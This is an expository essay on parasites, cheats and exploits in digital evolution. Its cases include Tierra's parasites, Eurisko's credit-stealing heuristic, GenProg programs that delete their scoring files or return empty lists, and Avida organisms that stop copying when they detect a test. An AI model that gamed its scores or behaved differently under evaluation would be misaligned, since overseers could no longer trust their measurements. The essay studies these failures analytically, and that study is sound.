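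The first cheat descended from the copier. Mutants that had lost the copying shape appeared early, but most were damaged copiers. One branch then diverged quickly and evolved a stronger attraction to the copier. It had an advantage because a molecule can't be copied while it is copying another, so a molecule that never copies can spend more of its time being copied. The copier's missed chances to reproduce are the cost *c* in the payoff example.

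Frequent errors kept cheats from evolving. Takeuchi and Hogeweg explain that errors fill the grid with inert molecules, and this dilution hurts cheats most, especially before they have evolved a strong attraction to the copier. To test this, they took a fully evolved cheat from a run with fewer errors and added it to one where the error rate was slightly too high for cheats to evolve, and it survived. So even if a world has no cheats because they have trouble getting started there, one that arrives from elsewhere can still survive.

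The copiers survived the cheats because of how the molecules were arranged in space. At the lowest error rate in the table, the molecules formed moving waves, with copiers at the front and cheats behind them. Copiers at the front reach empty squares first and have mainly other copiers as neighbours. Cheats can spread only where there are copiers to copy them, and as they crowd a region, copying there slows and decay empties squares again. The first copier's front could invade regions held by the second copier and its cheat, and the second copier's front could invade the area behind the first's front, where cheats were common, so neither pair could eliminate the other. The second cheat eventually died out in this run, after the first cheat evolved some attraction to both copiers, but the other three types persisted.

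Takeuchi and Hogeweg checked the role of space by thoroughly mixing the molecules, either from the start or partway through a run. Every mixed population soon went extinct. In the spatial version, where runs typically lasted about 500,000 steps, no population that survived the first few thousand steps died out at any error rate above 0.0001. Other starting molecules led to the same four types at low error rates. The binding rules are artificial, so the results are weak evidence about real RNA, but comparing the mixed and unmixed grids directly tests the effect of space.

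Local contact helps by raising *r*, because neighbours are often recent copies of the same molecule. It also confines the damage, because a patch overrun by cheats declines while copiers elsewhere keep replicating. But it does not always help. Tierra's social organisms also interacted with their immediate neighbours, and 0027aab exploited them by becoming one of those neighbours.

Stringmol, an automata chemistry, allows the same kind of cheating with programs instead of RNA. Its molecules are strings of instructions that bind to one another and execute, and a suitable pair can produce a copy of one partner. A string that binds well but lacks working code for copying can still be copied by others, even though it cannot copy them.

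### A heuristic that took credit for others' work

Cheating requires only a shared benefit and a way to claim it without earning it, so it can occur without organisms or molecules. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, developed at Stanford from 1976, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. It could modify these heuristics to make new ones. Each heuristic had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been, and the program could use Worth to decide which heuristics to apply first.

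Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He and his colleagues could not see what made it so valuable until they monitored it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 fits the definition of a cheat well, because it received a share of the credit for other heuristics' discoveries without contributing to them. It fits the biological cases less closely, because a high Worth led to a heuristic being used more, not directly to offspring, and because people did some of the selecting. In one long project, Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. H59 was also an exploit of a score, since Worth was a number that the programmers had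 defined. Calling it an exploit identifies the fault in the score, which could be manipulated, while calling it a cheat identifies how H59 manipulated it, by getting credit for other heuristics' work.

The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have altered any ordinary safeguard too. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify. This is a single incident, which Lenat describes in one paragraph without printing H59's code or saying how it arose.

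### Property rights in the Hayek economy

A protected record of discoverers stops one form of credit-taking, but it does not determine how much credit each contributor deserves. Eric Baum approached that problem with an artificial economy called Hayek, after the economist. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) describes the first version, whose price mechanism let a new agent enter only if its expected return was higher than that of its direct competitors.

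*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version. Each agent is a small program with some money. At each turn, the system auctions the right to act on a puzzle. An agent bids its estimate of what the puzzle will be worth after its moves, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, makes its moves and then receives whatever the next winner pays. The agent that completes the puzzle also collects a reward. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, supply the copies' starting money and take a share of their profits. Agents pay a small tax on computation, and the system removes any agent whose money falls below its starting sum.

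Suppose a puzzle carries a reward of 10 and three agents solve it in turn. Agent A pays 2 to act first, B pays A 5 for the next turn, and C pays B 8 and collects the 10. Their profits are 3, 3 and 2. An idle agent that makes no moves would have to outbid B to get a turn after A, say with 6. It leaves the puzzle unchanged, so B again offers 5, and the idle agent loses 1 each time it does this until it goes broke.

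Two rules make the idle agent's strategy fail. First, the puzzle's current owner has a property right, so it can refuse a low offer by outbidding it, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself. Second, money is conserved, so whatever one agent pays, another receives. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents accept only profitable trades under these rules, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the whole group earns from the world.

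They then broke each rule. In one set of runs, the system drew the winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids. In the example above, the idle agent could now bid 1 and occasionally win. If B then won the next auction with its bid of 5, the idle agent would make 4 for doing nothing, and A would get only 1 for work worth 5. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks in Blocks World, a puzzle about copying a stack of coloured blocks. With the rules intact, the best run solved almost 90 per cent of problems with 200 blocks, using hundreds of agents in sequence with a reward only at the end.

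Baum and Durdanovic also let money enter from outside, for example by giving new agents a free starting sum. Agents learned to live on the new money, and cooperation on the puzzles disappeared. The same thing happened more than once when a bug created money. When taxes drained money too fast, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents.

The random-auction runs are good evidence, since they differed from the normal system only in that respect. Baum and Durdanovic's wider claim is less secure. They list Eurisko, Tierra and Avida among the systems without enforced property rights, and suggest that many problems in natural ecosystems have the same cause. The comparison of biological ecosystems, markets and Eurisko goes back to Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988). The property-rights explanation fits Eurisko, where H59 profited because nobody owned a discovery. It also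 fits 0027aab, since an organism in Tierra owns its memory but cannot keep control of its processor once the pointer leaves its own code.

Hayek avoids confusion over who earned a reward by selling the entire puzzle to one agent at a time. Baum and Durdanovic contrast this with John Holland's classifier systems, in which many rules act at once and usually share the reward. A rule in those systems can profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action did harm, and no rule has a clear claim to the reward. *Economy of Minds*, a recent project, keeps the auctions but replaces Hayek's programs with prompted agents that share one language model. When agents must work at the same time, someone must first decide who owns what, because an auction cannot settle that by itself.

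## Which rules of an artificial world let parasites arise

Parasites appeared in Tierra's first run, and cheats evolved in simulated RNA once copying errors were rare enough. Programs have replicated and evolved in Avida since 1993, but researchers who wanted parasites there had to build them in. Avida is hard to reconcile with the conclusion some researchers have drawn from results like the first two, that exploitation arises wherever things replicate. *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (Spirov, 2023), for example, calls parasitism "ubiquitous, inevitable" and says that it arises as soon as the first replicators appear.

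### The argument for inevitability

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, imagine a replicator with two parts. One encodes the copying machinery, and the other is a signal that marks the replicator for copying. If an error deletes some of the code for the machinery, the shortened replicator still carries the signal, so its neighbours' machinery goes on copying it. Copying it also takes less time because it is shorter. Parasites can therefore always invade a population that has none.

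A replicator would be safe from parasites only if its recognition signal included all the code for its copying machinery, so that any deletion from that code also ruined the signal. Koonin and colleagues argue that such a replicator could not last. Checking a whole sequence takes more work than checking a short tag and brings no benefit while there are no parasites, so replicators with laxer checks take over and parasites can arise again. Their real examples are Sol Spiegelman's test-tube experiments, in which RNA molecules grew shorter over many rounds of copying, and viroids, small RNAs that cause disease in plants and depend entirely on the plant's machinery.

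Koonin and colleagues' argument depends on the assumptions that resources are limited and that shorter copies replicate faster. It also requires machinery that will copy a neighbour, as they acknowledge when they say that cheats emerge once there is a "distributable resource, such as a replicase". If a replicator's machinery can copy only its owner, a mutant that loses the machinery becomes sterile rather than parasitic.

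The claim is that parasites both emerge and persist. Koonin and colleagues expect a well-mixed population to collapse because parasites drive out the hosts they need, and they think separate compartments can allow both to survive. But compartments can also eliminate parasites. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* describes simulated cells in which a quarter of all genes were initially parasites that copied 50 per cent faster than useful genes. The parasites began to decline in the second generation and were almost gone after about 16. When a cell divides, chance gives some daughters fewer parasites than others, and those daughters do better. Parasites and useful genes did not coexist at any setting tested. Because the experimenters put these parasites in, the result counts only against persistence. In the simulated RNA, no cheats evolved at the highest error rate even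 though the molecules copied one another, which counts against emergence.

### In what sense Tierra's parasites were unprompted

Ray did not write any parasites himself, and he says that the ecological interactions in Tierra emerged spontaneously. In the same paper, he says that the operating system and instruction set "determine the topology of possible interactions between individuals", and he gives parasite and host as an example. Both can be true because the rules Ray chose allowed a program with a missing part to use a neighbour's.

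The most important of these rules is that an organism may run another's code. Without it, the bit flip that leads to the 45-instruction parasite would be lethal, because even the mutant mother needs a neighbour's copy procedure. Permission only to read that code would help a parasite much less. A program could copy a neighbour's procedure into its daughter, but the daughter would then carry those instructions and lose the advantage of being short.

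Template addressing lets a parasite find a neighbour's copy procedure. A jump in Tierra goes to the nearest matching pattern, even if that pattern is in another program, so a program that has lost its own copy procedure automatically uses a neighbour's. If jumps used fixed numerical addresses, the program would instead jump to whatever was now at the old address.

Templates also make it easy for a mutation to change an organism's length, because organisms use them to measure themselves. Ray notes that one in five possible bit flips in a template digit turns it into the opposite digit. The ancestor has 48 such digits, so 48 of its 400 possible single flips, or 12 per cent, change a template's pattern but leave the template intact. Most of these probably do damage, but at least one produces a parasite.

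The search limit determines how many hosts a parasite can reach. In a soup of 80-instruction organisms, the usual limit of 200 to 400 instructions covers between two and a half and five organisms in each direction, or about 1 per cent of the soup. A parasite can therefore run out of hosts locally while plenty survive elsewhere. A limit short enough to keep parasites out would also have kept the ancestor from finding its own end. Going by the addresses in Ray's listing, the ancestor has to search nearly 60 instructions ahead to find that end, and a parasite lying just in front of a host has to search about as far to find the host's copy procedure.

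Protection against overwriting keeps the host intact, so the next parasite can use it too. Without this protection, one program can simply replace another.

### Short genomes and the scheduler

The parasite copies 45 instructions and the ancestor 80, but the scheduler determines whether its shorter length gives the parasite an advantage. If copying time is roughly proportional to length *L*, and each turn supplies processor time proportional to *L*ᵖ, the number of turns a program needs per daughter is roughly proportional to *L*¹⁻ᵖ. The parasite therefore reproduces about (80/45)¹⁻ᵖ times as fast as the ancestor.

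| Scheduler setting *p* | Parasite's speed relative to the ancestor |
|---|---|
| 0 (same time for every organism) | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 (size-neutral) | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.56 |

At *p* = 1 the parasite gains no speed and still risks finding no host, so we would expect it to do badly. Ray's observations only partly support this. He saw small parasites proliferate under selection for small size, but for size-neutral runs (the longest lasted 2.86 billion executed instructions) he reports how long the organisms were, not how many were parasites.

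In Ray's runs, genomes of 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another 1 or 2 million, communities of organisms with about 400 to 800 instructions replaced them. These communities alternated between long periods when one or two genome lengths dominated and chaotic periods when, at times, no genotype produced identical offspring. Two of the communities died out after the dominant length had moved from the 400s to somewhere between 700 and 1,400. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as genomes grew, and at his usual rates a 1,400-instruction program would pick up between about 0.6 and 1.4 errors per copy.

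The size-neutral runs also used a search limit of 10,000 instructions, which reaches a third of the soup. This would have made hosts much easier to find, so even a count of parasites would not have separated the scheduler's effect from the limit's.

### Coreworld, Tierra and Avida

| World | Can a program overwrite another? | Can it run another's code? | Parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreworld | Yes | Yes | Hand-written replicators died out |
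| Tierra | No | Yes, within the search limit | Evolved from hosts |
| Avida, basic version | No | No | No means of arising |
| Avida with infection | No, but a parasite can enter a host | No, but a parasite runs its own code on the host's processor time | Introduced by researchers |

Accounts of Coreworld differ on why its replicators failed. Adami blames overwriting. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) attributes the failure to mutations, which produced many unstable organisms. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) also cites errors, and adds that a replicator of just two instructions often took over. A replicator that small could drop almost none of its code and use a neighbour's instead.

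*Computational Life* also reports an experiment which suggests that overwriting alone does not explain why Coreworld's programs died. In one set of runs, programs in a version of the language Forth shared a single unprotected memory of 65,536 bytes, close to the size of Tierra's soup. Replicators still emerged, typically after about 180 billion executed instructions. In a related version where none emerged, a hand-written replicator filled the memory and persisted. Mutations in the main version were rare, at one per 400,000 instructions, whereas Tierra's background rate was about one per 10,000. Coreworld's programs may therefore have died from the combination of overwriting, copying errors and a fragile language.

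Each program in Avida has its own private memory, so it cannot use a neighbour's copying code. According to Adami, Avida also allots basic processor time in proportion to genome length, to keep length from affecting the speed of reproduction. Leaving aside rewards for logic functions, a parasite would therefore not have reproduced faster by being short, even if it had access to a host.

Researchers introduced Avida's well-known parasites, which did not evolve from its hosts. Spirov credits Luis Zaman and colleagues with adding them in 2011. Fortuna and colleagues describe a parasite as a self-copying program that lives inside a host and runs on processor time taken from it. It can infect a host only if both perform at least one logic function in common, so a host becomes resistant when it no longer shares any function with the parasite. Other rules were possible, but the researchers chose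 this one to imitate a genetic model of infection. Under this rule, hosts and parasites evolve to perform different functions, which changes who can infect whom. Experiments of this kind can show how parasites affect a population, but not whether parasites would have appeared without being introduced.

Avida's predators are partly designed and partly evolved. Programmers had to write an instruction that kills a neighbour and transfers to the attacker some of the resources the neighbour had accumulated. A program becomes a predator when a mutation gives it that instruction.

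### Worlds where the replicators were unplanned too

Tierra and Avida normally start from a replicator written by hand, so perhaps their designers had already made the choices that matter. Other experiments have started from random material. The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran the earliest of these in 1953, on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes his world as a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a number. In every generation, each number copies itself to another cell at a distance equal to its value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. If another number occupied that cell in the previous generation, the arriving number makes a second copy, shifted from its starting cell by the other number's value. For example,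 a 3 in cell 10 puts a copy in cell 13, and if cell 13 held a 1, it puts another in cell 11. When two numbers land in the same cell, a further rule either changes them or removes both.

In *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, a translation of his first paper, Barricelli (2026) says that he chose reproduction rules that made symbiosis necessary. Numbers formed groups that reproduced together, and parasites followed. Ashford and colleagues list among his findings organisms that could reproduce only beside a host, and the host sometimes survived and sometimes died. An isolation test detects this same dependence. Barricelli published the work between 1954 and 1963, about three decades before Tierra. His rules met the central requirement of Koonin's argument from the start, because numbers multiplied with one another's help.

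The main experiments of *Computational Life* used about 131,000 random programs of 64 bytes each. The system repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran them as one for a limited number of steps, and separated them. The programs were written in an extension of Brainfuck, a language with only a handful of commands, and could rewrite themselves and each other. No one supplied a replicator or scored the programs, but replicators took over the population in 40 per cent of runs within 16,000 rounds. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) also obtained replicators from random programs, this time in the machine code of the Z80 microprocessor, and these replicators also came to solve mathematical tasks.

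Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report competing replicators and, in their Z80 version, groups that coexisted in a kind of symbiosis, but they mention parasites only when describing Tierra. The nearest thing to an attack is what they call "zero-poisoning" in one run. The first replicators could not tolerate zero bytes, which end loops in that run's language. Zeros accumulated, and a new family of replicators took over. The zeros were an environmental hazard rather than a parasite, because no program is known to have used them to reproduce.

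The rules of this world may make parasites scarce. Access is open, since either program in a pair can run or overwrite the other. But every program occupies 64 bytes and every pair has the same step limit, so a program that lost its copying code would not become shorter or get more steps. It would also risk being overwritten by the replicator it needed.

Parasites may also have been present but unnoticed. The 2024 paper recognised replicators by their effect on the whole population, which becomes much easier to compress when copies fill it. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector for individual replicators in *BFF*. It pairs a program with random bytes, runs the pair, moves the result into first place beside fresh random bytes, and repeats this five times in several parallel chains. A program counts as a replicator if this process reliably preserves at least 48 of its 64 bytes.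 Because the detector in effect tests each program in isolation, it cannot tell a parasite from a broken program.

Results from the detector have already changed one conclusion by showing that replicators can arise without interaction between programs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had argued that replicators arose mainly because programs modified one another. Knierim and colleagues found that the interacting population went through about 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared, while random strings needed only about 94,000 when drawn from a well-chosen mix of bytes and 29 million when uniformly random. A replicator still needs interaction to spread, as would a parasite.

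### Parasites that live by prediction

A parasite can exploit its host by predicting it, without running the host's code. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) models hosts that survive by guessing the next bits of their environment. A host that makes *n* guesses loses *c* for each and gains *r* for each correct one. If it is right a fraction *p* of the time, its net gain is (*pr* − *c*)*n*. The parasite tries to predict the host instead of the environment, and whatever it gains is taken from the host's gain.

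Suppose a host makes 10 guesses, loses 0.5 for each guess, gains 1 for each correct one and is right 70 per cent of the time. Its net gain is 2. A parasite makes 4 guesses about this host, is right 80 per cent of the time and takes 0.35 from the host for each correct guess. It takes 1.12 in total, leaving the host with 0.88.

A host can defend itself by behaving partly at random, although this makes some of its own guesses wrong. Seoane and Solé found that this defence helps only when parasites take a moderate amount from their hosts. Parasites that take very little die out anyway, and those that take a great deal survive even on hosts that behave completely at random. When both sides evolved, hosts often became more complex and so harder to predict, and parasites became more complex in response. In other runs, complexity stalled for long periods or collapsed. Adding even the simplest parasite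 to every host favoured more complex hosts, but it also caused the whole population to die out in environments that hosts could otherwise have survived.

The model shows that sealing off a host's code does not always prevent parasitism. If organisms can observe one another, and the world rewards them for predicting what others do, a parasite can exploit a host's behaviour alone. The model does not show whether parasites are inevitable, because it includes both the parasites and the rule that transfers income to them from the start.

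### Conditions for parasites

A parasite like Tierra's can arise only if organisms can use something that others need to reproduce, and can do without their own version of it. The evidence for this is good because it comes from reading the parasite's code as well as from comparing worlds that differ in many ways at once. Permissions are therefore the first thing to settle when designing any such world, including one for language-model agents.

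Borrowing must also save the borrower something. In Tierra it saved copying time, and the saving depended on the scheduler. The cheats in the simulated RNA saved time without having shorter genomes, so a short genome is not essential. The support for this condition is mostly arithmetic. It could be tested directly by running Tierra at several scheduler settings, with the search limit fixed, and counting the parasites.

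How soon parasites appear depends on how many mutations separate them from a host. The ancestor's marker for its copy procedure and the marker for its end differed in only one digit, so a single flip could turn one into the other. If they had differed in more digits, parasites might have taken longer to appear.

Whether parasites last depends on how freely they can reach hosts. If they can reach every host, they may destroy the population they live on, as happened when Takeuchi and Hogeweg mixed their molecules and in early experiments with Stringmol. If hosts are divided into cells that compete with one another, the parasites may die out instead. Tierra's search limit and the RNA model's grid gave parasites an intermediate level of access, and in both worlds they could coexist with their hosts.

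## Exploits of the score, the simulator and the test

An exploit is a way of gaining fitness that the designer did not intend, through a flaw in the score, the simulator or the test. A researcher can identify a parasite or a cheat by working out what each organism gets from the others, but to identify an exploit, the researcher also has to know what the designer wanted.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One account shows that whether a result counts as an exploit can depend on what the researchers wanted. A team wanted a six-legged robot to have a gait ready for any damage, so they evolved gaits for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground, but one evolved in which the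 robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution because the team wanted as many different gaits as possible. If the team had wanted the robot to carry a load on its back, the same gait would have been an exploit.

Tierra's parasites are not exploits, because Ray set no goal for them to subvert. His rules let any organism run another's code, and organisms could succeed only by leaving descendants. The parasites surprised Ray, who had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but they did not violate his intentions. Lehman and colleagues class them as an example of convergence with biology, separate from the stories about faulty scores and software bugs.

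A world without a score can still have exploits, because its designer may intend the rules to work in a particular way. Ray meant to stop organisms from writing to one another's memory, so a program that got around this protection would have exploited the simulator.

Avida provides a less clear case, in which some populations evolved genomes about twice as long as the ancestor's 50 instructions. The ancestor's copying loop copies one instruction per pass and then checks whether it was the last. In some organisms with an odd number of instructions, a mutation added a second copy instruction to the loop, so the check came only after every two instructions. In a genome of 51 instructions, the last one is the first of a pair, so the check misses it. The loop continues from the start of the genome and stops after copying 102 instructions, when the last one comes second in its pair. Nobody intended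 this, but the check that failed was in the organism's own code, not Avida's, so it is closer to an unusual mutation than to an exploit.

### Scores that miss the aim

When Karl Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored each virtual creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but according to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

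Height raised the score because a taller body moves its centre of mass further when it falls. If a rigid pole 10 metres tall topples without its foot slipping, its centre of mass ends up 5 metres to one side. Over ten seconds, its average speed is half a metre per second, without any muscles. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, so selection can favour each small increase in height. A walking creature must coordinate several moving parts before it can do as well.

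Sims removed the advantage by running each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, and only then starting to measure speed.

Revising a score can also open a new loophole. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better. These were long poles with a few large blocks at the top. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

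The revised score failed because it tracked one particular block. Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If "lowest part" means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a somersault earns nothing, because some part of a falling pole is always near the ground.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving altered versions of their code, and versions that pass more of the user's tests have more offspring. Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether they were the same numbers as in the input. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

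In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the experimenters had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the stored files when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring function gave full marks to that program and all the others.

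The deletion gave the program responsible no lasting advantage, because its competitors also got perfect scores. It damaged the experiment by removing the differences in score that selection depends on, which also made the program responsible harder to find. The permissions were partly at fault, because they let the evolving programs change the files that determined their scores.

In another project, the experimenters limited each program's processor time to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time. In all these projects, the experimenters eventually got working repairs by revising the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

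### Bugs in simulated physics and other software

Sims's creatures fell much as a real pole would, so the fault was in what he rewarded. Other exploits work only because a simulation differs from reality, and a perfect simulator would remove them without any change to the score.

Sims's attempts to evolve swimming produced an exploit of this kind. His simulator at first used the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The error is small for slow movements, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

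A weight on a spring shows where the extra energy comes from. Without friction, its total energy should stay constant, but the Euler method multiplies the energy by 1 + (*ω*Δ*t*)² at each step, where *ω* measures how fast the weight oscillates and Δ*t* is the length of a step. If *ω*Δ*t* is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1 per cent over 100 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows by about 170 per cent. A simulated creature that can turn such errors into forward motion gains energy it didn't have to supply, and it gains more by twitching faster. The simulator that Sims described in 1994 used a more accurate method, which estimated its own error and adjusted the length of the steps.

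Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator whose accuracy depended on the robots' own bodies. To save computing time, it used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and their time steps were so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, which added energy and made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers stopped this by raising the minimum body size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

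Evolved programs can also exploit the limits of computer arithmetic. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low mechanical stress. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the most violent landings were scored as the gentlest.

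An evolved program can also exploit a bug in a competitor's program. The same year, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away, and networks that did so on their first move won many games. The move was legal, but the opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

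Fixing one bug may only expose another. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search scored each arrangement using the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next results broke a different law of physics. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

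### How common exploits are

Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, invited through mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. Many are not about exploits. Of the 27 stories with their own headings, only 11 are in the categories for faulty scores and bugs, and the rest describe valid but unexpected solutions or resemblances to biology. Researchers sent in what had surprised them and the organisers then chose a collection of "greatest hits", so the sample favours striking results, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing unusual happened.

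The collection is therefore good evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of system, but not of how often they occur. Lehman and colleagues write that digital evolution probably surprises experimenters most often because they selected for something other than what they intended. This may well be true, but they have no count to support it, and they suggest surveying researchers as a next step.

Other sources may understate the problem. Papers usually report the final, successful version of an experiment, so they often leave out exploits that the experimenters fixed along the way. Experimenters also tend to notice an exploit when the results are too good to believe. Krcah's creatures improved almost tenfold, and in the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolved player found a bug that took the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. An exploit that raised a score by 5 per cent might go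 unnoticed.

The evidence is also better for some stories than for others. On his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating", and Lehman and colleagues link to videos of several other cases. The evidence for the 1997 tournament is mainly the recollections of the people involved.

### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

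Evolved networks can also exploit regularities in a test. Kai Olav Ellefsen and two colleagues wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were food in every generation so that no network could inherit the answers. Yet some of the best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. They solved the problem by randomising the order.

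Charles Ofria faced a harder version of this problem in Avida. He was studying how populations cope with high mutation rates by becoming more robust to mutation, but Avida's rewards for performing tasks let organisms adapt by copying themselves faster instead. He therefore tried to block every mutation that increased the rate of copying.

Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and tested the mutant alone in a separate environment. It removed mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents and kept the rest in the population. Ofria expected copying rates to stay level. They did for a while, then began to rise.

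Ofria realised that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. According to Lehman and colleagues, the organisms had evolved to recognise these numbers and stop copying themselves. The rule removed only mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents, so a mutant that did not copy itself during the test could stay in the population. There, with different inputs, it copied itself faster than before.

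Discover magazine (2005), which interviewed Ofria, gives a slightly different account, in which organisms stopped processing numbers when they recognised the test. That would also have been enough, since an organism that performs no tasks earns no extra processor time. Both accounts come from Ofria, and neither includes the code of such an organism, so it is unclear which is more accurate or how the recognition worked.

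This behavior could have evolved gradually, without any organism having a notion of a test. A mutant might perform a new task only when a certain binary digit of its input is 1, where the test input has a 0. It would look no better than its parent in the test, but in the population, where inputs vary at random, it would perform the task about half the time. If a later mutation makes it hold back only when two digits match the test input, it performs the task about three-quarters of the time, and with three digits about seven-eighths. Each version copies itself faster in the population than the last, but none looks faster in the test. The system removes every mutant whose improvement does show with the test inputs.

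Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so that the organisms could no longer recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, at random, and some passed the test by chance.

### Why acting at random worked

Suppose an organism performs a rewarded task with probability *p* on each occasion. It passes the test if it does not perform the task during the test, which has probability 1 − *p*. It then benefits in the population if it performs the task there, which has probability *p*. The chance of both is *p*(1 − *p*).

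| Probability of performing the task, *p* | Chance of passing the test | Chance of passing and then benefiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The chance, *p*(1 − *p*), peaks at one quarter when *p* = ½, where its slope, 1 − 2*p*, is zero. In the example Lehman and colleagues give, organisms that perform the task half the time have a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and half of those that pass then benefit.

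The same reasoning shows that Ofria removed most, but not all, of the advantage by matching the inputs. If an organism performs the task with probability *q* in the test and *p* in the population, its chance of passing the test and then benefiting is *p*(1 − *q*). An organism that recognises the test perfectly has *q* = 0 and *p* = 1, so it always succeeds. When nothing distinguishes the test from normal conditions, *q* must equal *p*, and the chance can't exceed one quarter.

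Repeating the test would reduce the advantage further. With *k* independent tests, the chance becomes *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is highest when *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). This maximum is about 15 per cent for two tests and 3.5 per cent for ten. As tests are added, the maximum keeps falling but never reaches zero, and the organisms that do best perform the task more rarely.

These figures apply to a single organism with one chance to benefit, and a lineage may do better with a different *p*. The system tested only new mutants, so exact copies of a mutant that had passed were not tested again. A mutant with *p* = 0.9 would pass only one time in ten, but its unmutated descendants would then perform the task 90 per cent of the time. If the same mutation kept recurring in a large population, a single pass could be enough to establish such a lineage. A high mutation rate reduces this advantage, because more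 of the descendants are tested. Lehman and colleagues do not report how often the organisms performed their tasks.

Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing, as the population ran, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. An organism could pass a separate test by not performing a task there, but it could not gain from the task in the population without copying itself faster, which the system now measured.

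### Is this deception?

Ofria told Discover that the organisms had in effect decided to "play dead". Biologists use this phrase for animals that lie still when a predator approaches. They call such behaviour deceptive if it evolved because it benefited the animal by making another animal respond wrongly. The animal need not think about the predator's beliefs. The organisms that recognised the test inputs fit this usage fairly well. They stopped copying in just the conditions where copying would have led to their removal, and the behaviour spread because the system then let them stay.

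Deception in the ordinary human sense requires having some idea of what another person believes and trying to change it. An organism in Avida does not deceive anyone in this sense, because it is a short program that follows different steps for different numbers and has no representation of Ofria, the test or the penalty for failing it.

Organisms that acted at random are hard to call deceptive in either sense, because they behaved just as randomly in the test as outside it. The system relied on one observation, which was not enough to measure behaviour that varied.

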